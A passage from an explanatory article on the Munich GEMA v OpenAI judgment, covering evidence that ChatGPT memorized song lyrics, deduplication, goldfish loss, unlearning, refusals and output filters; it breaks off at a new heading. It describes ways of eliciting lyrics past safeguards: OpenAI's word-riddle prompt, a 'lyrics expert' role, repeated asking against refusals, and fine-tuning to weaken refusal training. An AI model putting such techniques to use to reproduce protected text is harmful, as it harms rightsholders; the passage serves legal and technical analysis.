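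GEMA also relied on prima facie evidence, which lets a court assume the usual cause of a typical event until the other side shows a serious possibility of a different one. GEMA argued that if someone feeds a text into a system and the system later returns it, the system has normally stored it. OpenAI replied that experience supports no such rule. The judges wrote that they were convinced the lyrics were in the model, so they did not need a presumption against OpenAI. The Swiss data law website datenrecht.ch presents prima facie evidence as the court's own reasoning, but it was GEMA's submission.

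They reached that conviction from the chats, the parties' arguments and the research papers that GEMA had submitted. The judgment mentions no court-appointed expert.

### Could it have been chance?

The court ruled out chance because of the length and complexity of the lyrics, and cited Cooper and Grimmelmann without making a calculation. A rough one is easy to make. Suppose a model has learned German but not this song, and typically gives each correct token a probability of 1 in 20. Its chance of producing the 35-token chorus of "36 Grad" is:

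(1/20)³⁵ ≈ 1 in 3.4 × 10⁴⁵

A million attempts would improve this to about 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁹, which is still practically impossible.

The figure of 1 in 20 is an assumption, and some lyrics are more predictable than that. The thresholds that Cooper and colleagues set for 50-token book passages in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* provide a much more cautious one. The highest, 10⁻²¹, corresponds to a typical probability of 38% per token, so text that a model has not memorized should rarely reach it. They studied English books and a different model, which makes this only a rough guide to German songs. The table applies both figures to the four passages that the court singled out, assuming 1.4 tokens per word:

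| Passage | Tokens, roughly | Chance at 5% per token | Chance at 38% per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Über den Wolken" | 105 | Less than 1 in 10¹³⁶ | Less than 1 in 10⁴⁴ |
| "Es schneit" | 48 | Less than 1 in 10⁶² | Less than 1 in 10²⁰ |
| "36 Grad" | 35 | Less than 1 in 10⁴⁵ | Less than 1 in 10¹⁴ |
| "Männer" | 21 | Less than 1 in 10²⁷ | About 1 in 660 million |

Coincidence is not a serious explanation for the first three passages. It probably doesn't explain "Männer" either, but it is harder to rule out there than it first appears. A match anywhere in the song would have counted, and a 21-token passage can start at 280 places in a 300-token song. If the lawyers also tried 20 times, the chance of a coincidental match at 38% per token rises to roughly 1 in 120,000. Their question also contained the title word, which opens all four lines. If those four words are treated as given, only 11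 words remain, or about 15 tokens, and the chance rises to around 1 in 350.

That last figure rests on several assumptions that favour OpenAI, so the true probability of coincidence is almost certainly much lower. Still, the court's remark about long and complex lyrics applies less well to 15 words than to 14 lines.

OpenAI also described the answers as independent creations by a machine. Copyright law allows for two people writing the same thing independently, but the court rejected the comparison because OpenAI had trained its models on these texts.

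### The riddle and the charge of provocation

OpenAI's other explanation was that GEMA had provoked the answers. To show how a user can make ChatGPT print song lyrics, the company gave the court a riddle with 13 tasks. ChatGPT had to answer each task with one word, join the answers into a sentence and print it in lower case without comment.

One task asked for another word for "without breath", which in German is "atemlos". Another asked for 6 times 6. The next took the word "Laufrad", a child's balance bike, and replaced "Lauf" with a G to make "Grad". Later tasks asked for the surname of Manuel, Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup, which is also the German for "new", and for an electrical device with rotor blades that moves air. Together, the answers gave the first two lines of the chorus of "Atemlos" with words from "36 Grad" in between. The court described the words from "36 Grad"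 as the third and fourth lines of that song's chorus, although they are all in the third line in the court's own quotation.

The judges agreed with OpenAI that users can provoke outputs, but thought the riddle made GEMA's case more plausible. OpenAI had needed a long series of instructions that led away from the meaning of the songs, while GEMA had needed only a few plain questions.

The comparison is fair, but the riddle adds no evidence that the models had memorized the lyrics. It should work just as well on a model that had never seen either song, because the user supplies every word in disguised form. It would also work for a newly invented sentence. OpenAI therefore did prove that matching text alone is not evidence of memorization. But GEMA relied on more than a match. A user who asks "What is the chorus of '36 Grad'?" supplies almost none of its words, so the system has to get them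 from somewhere else.

Researchers also worry about this problem, which they call prompt leakage. Cooper raises it against *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the study that counted matches of only five words. Its researchers gave each model a detailed summary of a passage, about half as long as the original and in the same order, and asked it to write the passage in the author's style. They removed five-word phrases that also appeared in the prompt, but a summary can also reveal wording indirectly. In Cooper's invented example, the summary mentions a cold kitchen, two cups and a kettle, which makes parts of the original much easier to guess. GEMA's questions revealed only the songs' titles, so they leaked much less than those prompts.

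OpenAI also complained that GEMA had tested its prompts several times. Repetition cannot explain the longer matches, because 100 attempts make a coincidental match at most 100 times as likely. Repeated testing can bring out a text that the model reproduces only occasionally, but that text would still have come from the model.

OpenAI said that the "lyrics expert" role had pushed the model away from its neutral behavior, but the role supplied none of the lyrics. Researchers often go much further to get a chatbot to print memorized text. Cooper describes experiments in which Javier Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's programming interface to weaken its training against doing so. The altered model then produced pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. Such a test can be good evidence of what the model had memorized, though it is weak evidence of what ordinary users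 see.

Both sides accepted that no web search took place, and OpenAI, which runs the service, was well placed to object if that was wrong. A search would have been a far better alternative explanation, since it could have supplied complete and correct lyrics.

### How the test compares with research practice

Critics of the judgment have mostly objected to how little text ChatGPT reproduced. Wyczik (2025), in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objected that the court had inferred a copy from fragments such as a 25-word chorus. Andres Guadamuz, the law scholar who writes the TechnoLlama blog, called the outputs "decidedly underwhelming", although he accepts that ChatGPT reproduced parts of the lyrics.

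Only the passage from "Über den Wolken" clearly meets the researchers' usual minimum of 50 tokens. That minimum protects against the short accidental matches that occur when researchers compare huge amounts of generated text with whole books. GEMA's lawyers named a song and compared the answer with that song alone, which left far fewer opportunities for an accidental match. A 25-word chorus produced on request is therefore stronger evidence of memorization than a 25-word match found by searching many books.

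OpenAI's admission that it trained on the lyrics also helps GEMA's case. Outside researchers usually have to show that a text was in the training data before they can say that a model memorized it, but GEMA did not have to. Even so, not every match shows memorization, because a model can complete short, predictable phrases without having memorized them.

GEMA's evidence, as published, also lacks three things that a researcher would normally report.

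The lawyers did not use control songs. They could have asked for lyrics that the models could not have seen, such as unpublished songs written for the test, and counted how many words ChatGPT got right. This would have measured how often the method produces a convincing match without memorization. The test would have added little for "Über den Wolken", because no model will guess 14 lines, but it would have been useful for "Männer", especially if the control songs also had verses in which every line begins with the title word.

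The judgment gives no count of attempts, but the count matters little in determining whether the model has memorized the lyrics. If ChatGPT printed the chorus of "36 Grad" correctly in only one of 1,000 chats, that would still be far too often for coincidence.

The judgment also contains no token probabilities. The court treated measuring them as a method for cases in which nobody knows the training data. Comparing texts is enough to show that the model contained the lines ChatGPT got right, but not the lines it got wrong. After OpenAI's admission, this is the most important of the three gaps because the court made a finding about the complete lyrics.

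Wyczik also wants courts to look for token probabilities, repeatable extraction, longer passages and "exposure", which ranks a text's probability against those of similar alternatives. These requests are sensible. He also wants courts to assess economic harm, which may matter for damages but doesn't affect whether a model contains a song.

### From some of the lines to all of them

In paragraph 203, the court stated that the lyrics had been taken "completely" ("vollständig") into the model's parameters. But all nine outputs contained errors, and for four of the songs the court had identified only part of the lyric as correct. The court did not explain how the outputs for those four songs prove that the rest of each lyric was in the parameters.

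The court's conclusion that the lyrics were adopted completely seems to come from its definition of memorization as a complete adoption of training data in the parameters. It found memorization by checking whether the lyrics were recognisable in the outputs. But this test can succeed when a model has memorized only part of a song. For "36 Grad", ChatGPT gave the right chorus and an invented first verse, which a model that had memorized only the chorus could have produced.

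GEMA argued that random decoding caused the errors in the outputs, which would support the claim that the model contained the complete lyrics. The court set this out as GEMA's allegation but never explicitly adopted it.

The weaker finding, that each model contained substantial parts of the lyrics, is much better supported. It might have been enough for the court, since its order forbids OpenAI to reproduce the texts "in whole or in part". But the stronger wording has already shaped how lawyers explain the case. The law firm Heuking (2025) told readers that the court had found infringement only because users could obtain the lyrics in full. A reader who relied on that might wrongly conclude that a model that reproduces only choruses is legally safe.

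Wyczik makes the opposite mistake when he concludes from the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter that models cannot store entire works word for word. The 450 MB he calculates for a model with one billion parameters is enough for about 300,000 lyrics of 1,500 characters, even without compression.

### The research papers and OpenAI's negligence

GEMA submitted its research papers as a numbered series of exhibits under K 23, and the court used four of them for different purposes:

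| Paper | What the court took from it |
|---|---|
| Carlini and others, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021) | Models can contain training data that others can extract; OpenAI knew of the problem |
| Yang and others, *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2024) | Repetition is the suspected cause; certainty measures can detect memorized text |
| Cooper and Grimmelmann, *The Files are in the Computer* (2025) | Models can contain training data; long matches are not chance |
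| Nasr and others, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) | OpenAI received a further warning about one of its own models |

These papers made it credible that a model can memorize text, but they could not show that GPT-4 or GPT-4o had memorized these nine songs. The evidence for that had to come from the chats. The court mostly kept these two questions separate. Its reliance on a paper about computer code is a little awkward, because code is more repetitive and predictable than most prose, but the court cited the paper for general points that other research supports.

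Cooper and colleagues warn that people who cite this research in lawsuits do not always check whether their own evidence meets its standards. Cooper reports that plaintiffs and prospective plaintiffs had asked about using *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* in copyright cases, although its main figures depend on five-word matches.

In Munich, the papers also helped establish fault. OpenAI asked to pay compensation instead of obeying the order to stop, but section 100 of the Copyright Act allows this only for infringers who acted neither intentionally nor negligently. GEMA's claim for damages also required fault. The court found in paragraph 232 that OpenAI had been at least negligent because it had known since 2021 that its models memorized training data and might therefore infringe copyright.

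The court based this on how the 2021 study came about. OpenAI had helped Carlini's team confirm its results for GPT-2, and one of the team worked for OpenAI when the study was published. Nasr's team later told OpenAI, before publishing, what it had extracted from GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI could hardly claim that it didn't know of the risk when it released GPT-4.

OpenAI also argued that it had misjudged an unsettled area of law. The court agreed that the highest courts had not yet decided how far copyright reaches in these cases, but held that this did not excuse OpenAI. A company that knows a court might rule against it bears that risk, and OpenAI had not claimed to have sought legal advice.

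The finding rests on a general risk. The 2021 study gave OpenAI a reason to check for memorized lyrics, although it could not show that a later model would memorize "Bochum" or "Atemlos". The court considered that reason enough under the strict duty of care that German copyright law imposes. Whether the risk came true for these songs is a separate question, and only the outputs could show that.

### Who should produce better evidence

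Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a two-part blog post, argues that the court misread how machine learning works. That criticism weakens the legal claim that memorized text is a copy more than it weakens the factual inference that the lyrics were in the model, which requires very little theory about how a model works internally. The same is true of an objection by the legal scholars Leistner and Antoine. According to Okoń's *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, they hold the minority view that memorization is not reproduction because nobody can identify a specific work within the parameters. Even if nobody can locate a song in the parameters, one can still conclude from the outputs that the model has memorized it.

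Guadamuz defends the use of outputs as evidence but goes too far when he calls them the only evidence of memorization. OpenAI can calculate the probability that its models assign to each lyric, including the lines that ChatGPT got wrong. No such calculation from OpenAI appears in the published judgment. One showing that the models gave the real verses no more probability than invented ones would have been the obvious reply to GEMA. Because of the secrecy orders, we can't be sure that the court file contained no such calculation.

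In *GEMA v OpenAI memory is fragile garbage lasts forever*, Open Future interprets the judgment as requiring developers to prove that their models do not keep training texts, and doubts that they could prove this to lawyers' satisfaction. The court did not formally reverse the burden of proof, since it found GEMA's evidence convincing. In practice, though, a claimant who can show a few matching lines now has a good chance of persuading a German court, and the developer is best placed to respond. Open Future also finds some of GEMA's evidence thin and suggests a shared minimum threshold for what counts as memorization.

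A threshold based only on word count would be a poor solution because it would treat 50 words of a stock contract clause as better evidence of memorization than 25 words of an unusual chorus. A rule that compared the probability the model assigns to a text with the probability it assigns to similar texts outside its training data would avoid this problem, but a claimant would need the developer's cooperation to apply it to a closed model.

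OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and the case went to the Munich Higher Regional Court. Under German procedure, an appeal court normally accepts the lower court's findings of fact unless there are specific reasons to doubt them. The unexplained step from partial outputs to complete lyrics could be such a reason. The judges could ask an expert to measure the token probabilities if they considered this step important and OpenAI still has the two models.

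## Deduplication, changed training and unlearning

The parties also disagreed about whether OpenAI could have kept the lyrics out of its models and whether it could still remove them. GEMA told LG München I that OpenAI could license the lyrics or train a model on effectively deduplicated data. OpenAI replied that nobody can undo a training run and that current research offers no way to make a model "unlearn" particular content. Deduplication probably works less well for lyrics than GEMA implied. OpenAI was largely right about unlearning, but it could still train a new model without the lyrics.

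### Finding near-duplicate pages

Software can easily find identical documents by computing a hash of each one, a number that depends on the whole text, and keeping one document per hash. But a single different character changes the hash, and two websites that print the same song almost never have identical pages.

To find pages that are merely similar, developers compare short sequences of words. Suppose two pages contain the same 300-word lyric. A program takes words 1 to 5, then words 2 to 6, and so on, which gives 296 five-word sequences. Each page also has 500 sequences of its own, from menus, comments and adverts. The usual measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of sequences the pages share by the number of different sequences on both pages together:

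J = 296 / (296 + 500 + 500) = 296 / 1,296 ≈ 0.23

A typical threshold is 0.8, the value in *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which documents a collection of Somali web pages. The program would therefore keep both pages, although they contain the same song word for word. Far less additional text would be enough, because the similarity falls below 0.8 once each page has more than 37 sequences of its own, or roughly 37 extra words.

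Checking every pair of pages directly would take too long, since a billion pages form about 500 quadrillion pairs. A method called MinHash avoids most of these comparisons:

1. A hash function gives each word sequence a random-looking number, always the same number for the same sequence.
2. For each page, the program keeps only the smallest of these numbers.
3. It repeats this with other hash functions. With 64 of them, each page shrinks to a list of 64 numbers, called its signature.
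4. It divides the signatures into bands, for example 16 bands of four numbers, and selects two pages for comparison only if they agree on an entire band.
5. It calculates the actual similarity of the selected pages, groups those above the threshold, and usually keeps one page from each group.

The smallest number is useful because each of the 1,296 sequences in the example is equally likely to receive it. The two pages have the same minimum only if it belongs to one of the 296 shared sequences, and the probability of that is 296/1,296, the Jaccard similarity. The proportion of matching numbers in two signatures therefore estimates how similar the pages are. For a similarity *s* and *b* bands of *r* numbers, the chance that the program selects a pair is:

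1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With 16 bands of four, it would select the two lyric pages about 4% of the time, and the check in the last step would then reject them.

### Finding repeated passages

The other main method looks for repeated passages, whatever text surrounds them. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) joined all the documents in a dataset into one long text and built a suffix array. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of the text, and the array lists the suffixes from every position in alphabetical order. This puts suffixes that start with the same words next to each other.

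Suppose the whole dataset consists of "The last ferry leaves at dawn" and "We missed the last ferry home". The sorted list then includes these neighbours:

| Suffix | Next suffix in the list | Shared opening words |
|---|---|---|
| "ferry home" | "ferry leaves at dawn…" | 1 |
| "last ferry home" | "last ferry leaves at dawn…" | 2 |
| "the last ferry home" | "the last ferry leaves at dawn…" | 3 |

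The program can find that "the last ferry" occurs twice by going through the list once and comparing each suffix with the next. Lee and colleagues looked for repeats of at least 50 tokens, then removed the repeated passage from one of the documents and kept the rest. The 300-word lyric has perhaps 420 tokens, so this method would find it on both pages.

The suffix array stores only the position where each suffix starts, which takes about 8 bytes per token. The array for a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, such as Meta's for Llama 3, would still take up about 120 TB.

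### How much deduplication helps

Lee and colleagues tested both methods on C4, a collection of 360 million web pages. Its creators had already removed some duplicates, yet one 61-word piece of advertising text still occurred more than 60,000 times. The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on three versions of the data. They had each model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt, and counted the tokens that belonged to an exact copy of at least 50 tokens from the training data:

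| Training data | Copied tokens after one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate pages removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

After one pass through the training data, each method had reduced copying at least tenfold but had not eliminated it, and the models were generally no worse at predicting other text. Given the first 32 tokens of a text, even the models trained on deduplicated data continued it correctly more often if the original dataset had contained duplicates of it. The researchers suggested that stricter deduplication might be necessary. A second pass increased copying in both of those models, perhaps because it repeated the same data.

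These models are old and small, but later research supports the same conclusion. *FictionalQA* (2025), in its review of earlier work, reports that careful deduplication reduces memorization and often improves a model's overall performance. According to *DataComp-LM* (2024), OpenAI already deduplicated the training data for GPT-3 with MinHash. The company has not published how it prepared the data for GPT-4 or GPT-4o. GEMA asked for a corpus that was "actually effectively" deduplicated, which leaves open whether OpenAI had already removed some duplicates.

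Developers now often combine several deduplication methods. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model family, the Allen Institute for AI first removed identical documents, then near-duplicates with MinHash, and finally repeated passages of at least 500 bytes with suffix arrays. The last two steps reduced the collection from 12.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also removes identical documents first, then uses MinHash to select pairs and compares them by edit distance, counted in tokens.

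To process so much text quickly, the Olmo developers divided their documents into 32 parts and ran MinHash on each part separately, so this step could not match near-copies in different parts. Suppose 50 websites have nearly identical pages with the same song. If these pages are distributed at random and each part keeps only one of those it receives, about 25 will remain. The suffix arrays may catch some of these, but the developers divided the data for that step too.

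Some developers also keep several copies on purpose. *UltraData-Code* (2026) describes a collection of computer code that keeps half of each group of near-duplicates, so a group of 1,000 files would be cut to 500. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists how many copies to keep among the central questions in removing repeated passages. A developer's statement that it deduplicated its data is therefore little help in working out how many copies of a particular song remain.

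### How lyrics escape

Lyrics are difficult to deduplicate because websites transcribe them differently. One changed word alters five of the five-word sequences. If two pages contain only the same 300-word song, seven such differences spread through the text reduce their similarity to 0.79, just below the threshold. Ten evenly spaced differences also defeat the search for exact passages, because they divide the song into matching runs of about 29 words, or 41 tokens. The model would then train on all the copies, and Shilov and colleagues found that slightly different copies reinforce one another almost as strongly as identical ones.

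Developers can reduce the problem by ignoring capital letters, accents and extra spaces, as the *UltraData-Code* pipeline does. That would not match "gehn" with "gehen", two of the spellings ChatGPT used in "Es schneit". Edit distance handles such cases much better, since seven changed words in 300 leave the texts about 98% similar. But on whole pages it has the same weakness as Jaccard similarity, because it also compares the text around the song.

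A search for repeats of at least 50 tokens will also miss short quotations, such as a review or forum post that quotes only the chorus of "36 Grad" or the four lines from "Männer". Lowering the minimum would find more of these quotations, but it would also delete many ordinary phrases.

Lee and colleagues' method looks for passages that appear in more than one document, so it does not remove choruses repeated within a single song page. This is probably a minor problem, since repeats on the same page add little to memorization. The method also misses translations, because they share almost no word sequences with the original. But translations contribute little to the model's ability to recite the song, since they do not train it on the German wording.

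Even if deduplication leaves only one copy of a song, a model may train on it more than once. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) argues that developers have used up the best public text and must now train on the same data several times. In four passes, a model would train four times on a song that remains on one page. That was too few for exact reproduction in the Hubble experiments, though a larger model might need fewer repetitions than the Hubble models did. Thorough deduplication would probably prevent much of the recitation that GEMA found, but a model might still reproduce some choruses.

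Deduplication can also remove useful text. Lee and colleagues point out that models need to memorize some things, such as the answers to factual questions. They also warn that lines crediting an author often appear on many pages, so a program might delete the credit and leave the work. Lyricists could lose their credits this way, even though the measure is meant to protect them.

### Leaving songs out or licensing them

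Removing particular songs is easier than finding every duplicate, because the developer knows what to look for. A program can measure containment, the share of a lyric's word sequences that appear on a page. Both pages in the earlier example contain all 296 sequences, so they score 1 regardless of how much other text they have. A version with ten changed words would still score about 0.83. *INFUSER* (2026) used containment and Jaccard similarity to check whether two datasets overlapped. The same approach could find the nine songs in a training set, and a collecting society could supply a much longer list of songs.

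Developers can also respect opt-outs when they assemble training data, as the makers of the Swiss open model *Apertus* (2025) did. But opt-outs may not work for individual songs. GEMA argued in Munich that robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers should avoid on a website, can block web addresses but cannot identify individual works. A crawler that relies on robots.txt may still collect a song from a fan page that has no such block.

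A licence can make the copies lawful, though it does not reduce memorization. The court pointed out that OpenAI could avoid the effect of the ban by taking one. It is less clear what licence OpenAI could have bought, because GEMA told the court that its published licence model for generative AI covered musical songs and did not apply to the lyrics in dispute. GEMA also had not offered OpenAI any particular licence model.

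### Changing how the model trains

Training itself can also make exact copying less likely. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, proposed skipping some tokens when calculating the loss. The model still reads the whole text, but the software ignores its prediction for, say, one token in four. With *G* = 0 for a skipped token and *G* = 1 for any other, the formula is:

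goldfish loss = −(1 / number of counted tokens) × Σ G_i log p(token_i | preceding text)

The model never learns the skipped tokens from that text, so it has to guess them later from general patterns. The software uses a hash of the preceding tokens, 13 in the researchers' recommended setting, to decide whether to skip the next one. A passage that occurs again with the same wording therefore has the same gaps. If the gaps changed each time, the model would eventually learn all the tokens.

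The goldfish loss protects unusual wording better than formulaic lines, because skipped tokens are easier to predict in formulaic lines. Suppose a 35-token chorus has nine skipped tokens, and the model gives each of the other 26 a probability of 99.9%. If it gives each skipped token a probability of 95%, it will still reproduce the chorus in 61% of attempts. If it gives each only 30%, it will succeed about once in 52,000 attempts.

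Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over the same 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorized 84 of them with ordinary training and none when training skipped one token in four. With skipping, the model has to train on about a third more text to learn from the same number of tokens.

The goldfish loss also works in larger models. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model trained without it reproduced most test passages almost perfectly after 128 exposures, with ROUGE-L scores above 0.95. With the goldfish loss, the scores stayed below 0.4, although training skipped only 2% of the tokens. The Apertus developers used the method for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. They inserted passages from public-domain books into the training data up to 128 times, and on average the model reproduced them no better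 than passages it had not seen.

Its failures are more relevant to songs. Only 22 of 10,672 test passages had a ROUGE-L score of 0.7 or higher, and all came from famous works, including poems by Keats, plays by Shakespeare and the Bible. These works also appeared repeatedly in the web data, in slightly different versions. Apertus used the preceding 50 tokens to choose which tokens to skip, so one extra line break could change the choices for the next 50 tokens. The model could then learn from one version what it had skipped in another. If training skips one token in four, independently in each of three versions, only one token in 64 is skipped in all three. Lyrics are likely to have the same problem, since they are short, famous texts that websites format in different ways.

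Avoiding an exact copy may not be enough in a German court either, because a verse with a few wrong words could easily remain recognisable.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, tried to collect memorized text in neurons (a network's small computing units) that a developer can delete. They reserved 30% of the neurons in certain layers of a small model. Each training text had an ID that switched on a fixed selection of the reserved neurons, while the remaining neurons were active for every text. Training on other texts seldom disturbs a song's selection, so details specific to the song should collect there. After training, the developer removes all the reserved neurons.

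The researchers also tested models with up to 1.7 billion parameters on a mixture of web text and repeated children's stories. Removing the reserved neurons closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and on unseen ones. The models still predicted new stories about as well as ordinary models did, so they still benefited from the repetition. However, some memorization may remain, and the researchers did not test whether someone could extract the stories with more determined methods.

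The method also needs every copy of a text to have the same ID. It tolerated errors in up to 10% of the IDs but worked much worse at 50%. A developer would therefore have to identify the different versions of a song first, and could then simply delete them.

### Unlearning

Unlearning starts with a trained model. The simplest method reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to increase the loss on the unwanted text. This can damage the model's other abilities, so some methods also train on ordinary text to keep the loss on it low. Others train the model to prefer a harmless alternative to the memorized text, or try to find the neurons responsible for the memorized text and switch them off.

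Ghosal and colleagues judged such removal by how much it increased the loss on the memorized text and on other text. Ideally, the loss rises only on the memorized text. The best comparison would be with a model that had never trained on the song, because successful unlearning should leave the lyrics no easier to predict than they would be for that model. For a large model, though, that comparison would require the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid.

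A model can still reproduce a song after its loss on the lyrics has risen. Greedy decoding will produce a whole verse as long as each correct token remains the most likely one, even if random sampling almost never produces the verse exactly. A tester who only asked the chatbot a few times might therefore wrongly conclude that the model had forgotten the song. A thorough test would also examine the token probabilities, prompt the model with the opening words and look for near-copies.

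Memorized text in ordinary language seems especially hard to remove. Ghosal and colleagues trained small models on 20,000 children's stories plus 100 more repeated 128 times. In a second experiment, they added random tokens to the 100 repeated stories. They then tried two ways of finding and switching off the neurons responsible for the memorized text. Removing the stories damaged the model's general ability more than removing the random tokens did, and one of the methods was much less effective on the stories.

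They attribute this to the model memorizing natural text with the same components it uses for language in general. They also proved that training a simplified network does not produce a solution that keeps the two separate. Huang and colleagues likewise found that models rely on their general language ability to produce memorized text. A German pop lyric is closer to a children's story than to random tokens, so it would probably also be hard to remove, although nobody has run this experiment on GPT-4.

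Text can return after further training if unlearning has only made it harder to extract. For example, a model might give each token of a 35-token chorus a probability of 99%. If unlearning reduces the first token to 1% and leaves the other 34 unchanged, the chance of an exact copy falls from 70% to 0.7%. If the developer later trains the model on other German songs, and this raises the first token to 50%, the chance climbs back to about 36%. The new training data doesn't have to include the chorus, because unlearning left most of it in the model. A user could get the same effect without further training by typing the first word.

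There is some evidence that earlier memorization can persist in this way. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that exact copying still rose slightly when a model with 405 billion parameters was trained further on Wikipedia articles using the goldfish loss. The paper suggests that the model had probably memorized the skipped tokens during its original training. Javier Rando also got ChatGPT to reproduce pieces of newspaper articles by fine-tuning it. Neither experiment tested unlearning, but both suggest that suppressing a text can leave much of it in the weights. OpenAI repeatedly adjusts its models after their main training, so it would have to test for an unlearned song again after each adjustment.

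OpenAI's claim that unlearning is impossible is too strong if it means that a developer cannot make a model less likely to print a song. The company told the court that it already takes many measures to prevent its models from generating text that resembles their training data. The claim is much more convincing if it means that a developer cannot remove a song completely and reliably without harming the model. The court recorded as undisputed that researchers had not yet found a complete way to prevent outputs that resemble training data.

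### Retraining in six months

OpenAI could still train a new model. The company estimated that this would take six months, and the court relied on that estimate when it refused extra time to comply. The Apertus developers estimate that their 70-billion-parameter model would take about 90 days to train on 4,096 processors, so six months seems plausible for a large developer.

Retraining on the same data in the same way would probably lead to the same memorization. OpenAI would first have to remove the songs, license them or reduce the number of copies enough to prevent memorization. Retraining for only nine songs would also make little sense, because another rightsholder could bring a similar claim over a tenth soon after the new model was ready. Checking a large repertoire before training would be cheaper than retraining after each lawsuit.

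OpenAI warned that a broad ban might force it to withdraw its service from Germany. The court did not consider this disproportionate, partly because other companies could still offer models that were licensed or did not infringe. It did not decide whether a deduplicated model would have been free of the lyrics, or tell OpenAI which method to use. Because its order also covers parts of the texts, a new model that could still reproduce the chorus of "36 Grad" but not the verses would presumably violate it.

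## Output filters and refusals

A developer can try to stop its chatbot from printing a song that remains in the model's weights. It can train the model to refuse requests for lyrics, add instructions to each conversation, or run a separate program that compares answers with protected texts. GEMA told LG München I that OpenAI influenced ChatGPT's answers partly by choosing whether to use filters. OpenAI said it took many measures, but the published judgment describes only one, which was adjusting the weights so that the model avoids unwanted content. The judgment does not record whether a filter checked the answers that GEMA's lawyers received.

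### Training a model to refuse

Models learn to refuse mostly in the second phase of training. If the example answers to requests for lyrics are polite refusals, the model learns to give a high probability to an opening such as "I can't share the full lyrics". After that opening, the rest of a refusal is the most likely continuation.

This training may barely change the probability of a song's later lines once its first line is in the text. That could explain why, in the test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o refused far more often when asked for a song by title than when given its opening words.

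Refusals also depend partly on chance. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time, somebody who asks in ten separate chats has a 40% chance of getting at least one answer. Because the model refuses without comparing anything to the actual lyrics, it can also refuse to reproduce texts that are out of copyright, as GPT-4 did with some old books.

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Respect creators and their rights" among the rules, along with complying with the law and protecting privacy. The blogger thezvi writes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* that the two examples for this rule were reproducing the lyrics of a song and reproducing a paywalled article. In a later version of the spec, the first example was a plain request for a song's lyrics by title and artist, according to a review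 quoted in a comment on thezvi's blog. GEMA's lawyers opened their chats with almost the same question.

OpenAI published the rule in its Model Spec a few days before it released GPT-4o, so the rule must have been public when GEMA obtained lyrics from that model. Although the Model Spec is good evidence of OpenAI's intentions, it is therefore weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaves.

### Instructions to the chatbot

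A company can also place standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's first message. These are part of the model's input and affect the probability of the next token as any other text would. They do not change the model's weights, so the company can rewrite them within minutes, but other text in the conversation can weaken their effect.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that determines which instructions a model should follow, including the Model Spec itself and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers who build on its models, and users. The rule on creators' rights is supposed to outrank a user's wishes. GEMA tested this ranking to some extent by giving its custom agents the role of lyrics expert.

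An outsider can sometimes tell whether a refusal or a filter stopped an answer. A refusal is ordinary text from the model and usually starts at the beginning of the answer. A filter may cut an answer off mid-sentence, and some services return a code for the reason.

### How a filter finds a match

A filter needs a store of protected texts, which the company must prepare in advance. The program first normalises the text by removing differences that should not matter. It might change capitals to lower case, delete punctuation and reduce double spaces to single ones. In "Es schneit", "geh'n" would then match "gehn", but "gehen" would still differ.

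As in deduplication, the program then cuts the text into overlapping sequences. With a five-word window, the 11-word sentence gives seven sequences. When the chatbot produces an answer, the program processes it the same way and looks up each sequence in the store.

A Bloom filter makes this lookup fast and needs little memory. It is a long row of bits, all set to 0 at the start. To store a sequence, the program applies several hash functions, each of which points to one position in the row, and sets those bits to 1. To look up a sequence, it calculates the same positions. If any of those bits is 0, the sequence is certainly not in the store. If all are 1, the sequence is probably there, but other sequences may have set the same bits by coincidence. For *n* sequences, *m* bits and *k* hash functions, the chance of such a false match is about:

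(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

Suppose a collecting society supplies one million lyrics of 300 words each. With a window of ten words, each lyric gives 291 sequences, so the filter has to store 291 million. An answer of 500 words requires 491 lookups:

| Bits per sequence | Hash functions | Size of the filter | False matches per lookup | 500-word answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.36 GB | 0.8% | 98% |
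| 20 | 14 | 0.73 GB | 0.007% | 3% |
| 30 | 21 | 1.09 GB | 0.00006% | 0.03% |

Even a false-match rate of 0.8% would disrupt nearly every long answer. Tripling the filter's memory solves this, and the filter would still fit on an ordinary phone. Alternatively, the program can compare each apparent match with the full text. This requires a second data store, because a Bloom filter cannot show which song a sequence came from.

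Once the program finds a match, it can block the answer, cut it off, or have a model rewrite the passage. If the chatbot displays words as it generates them, a filter with a ten-word window cannot detect a match before the tenth word, and by then the user has seen nine. The company can avoid this by holding back the latest words, which causes a short delay.

### What companies check for

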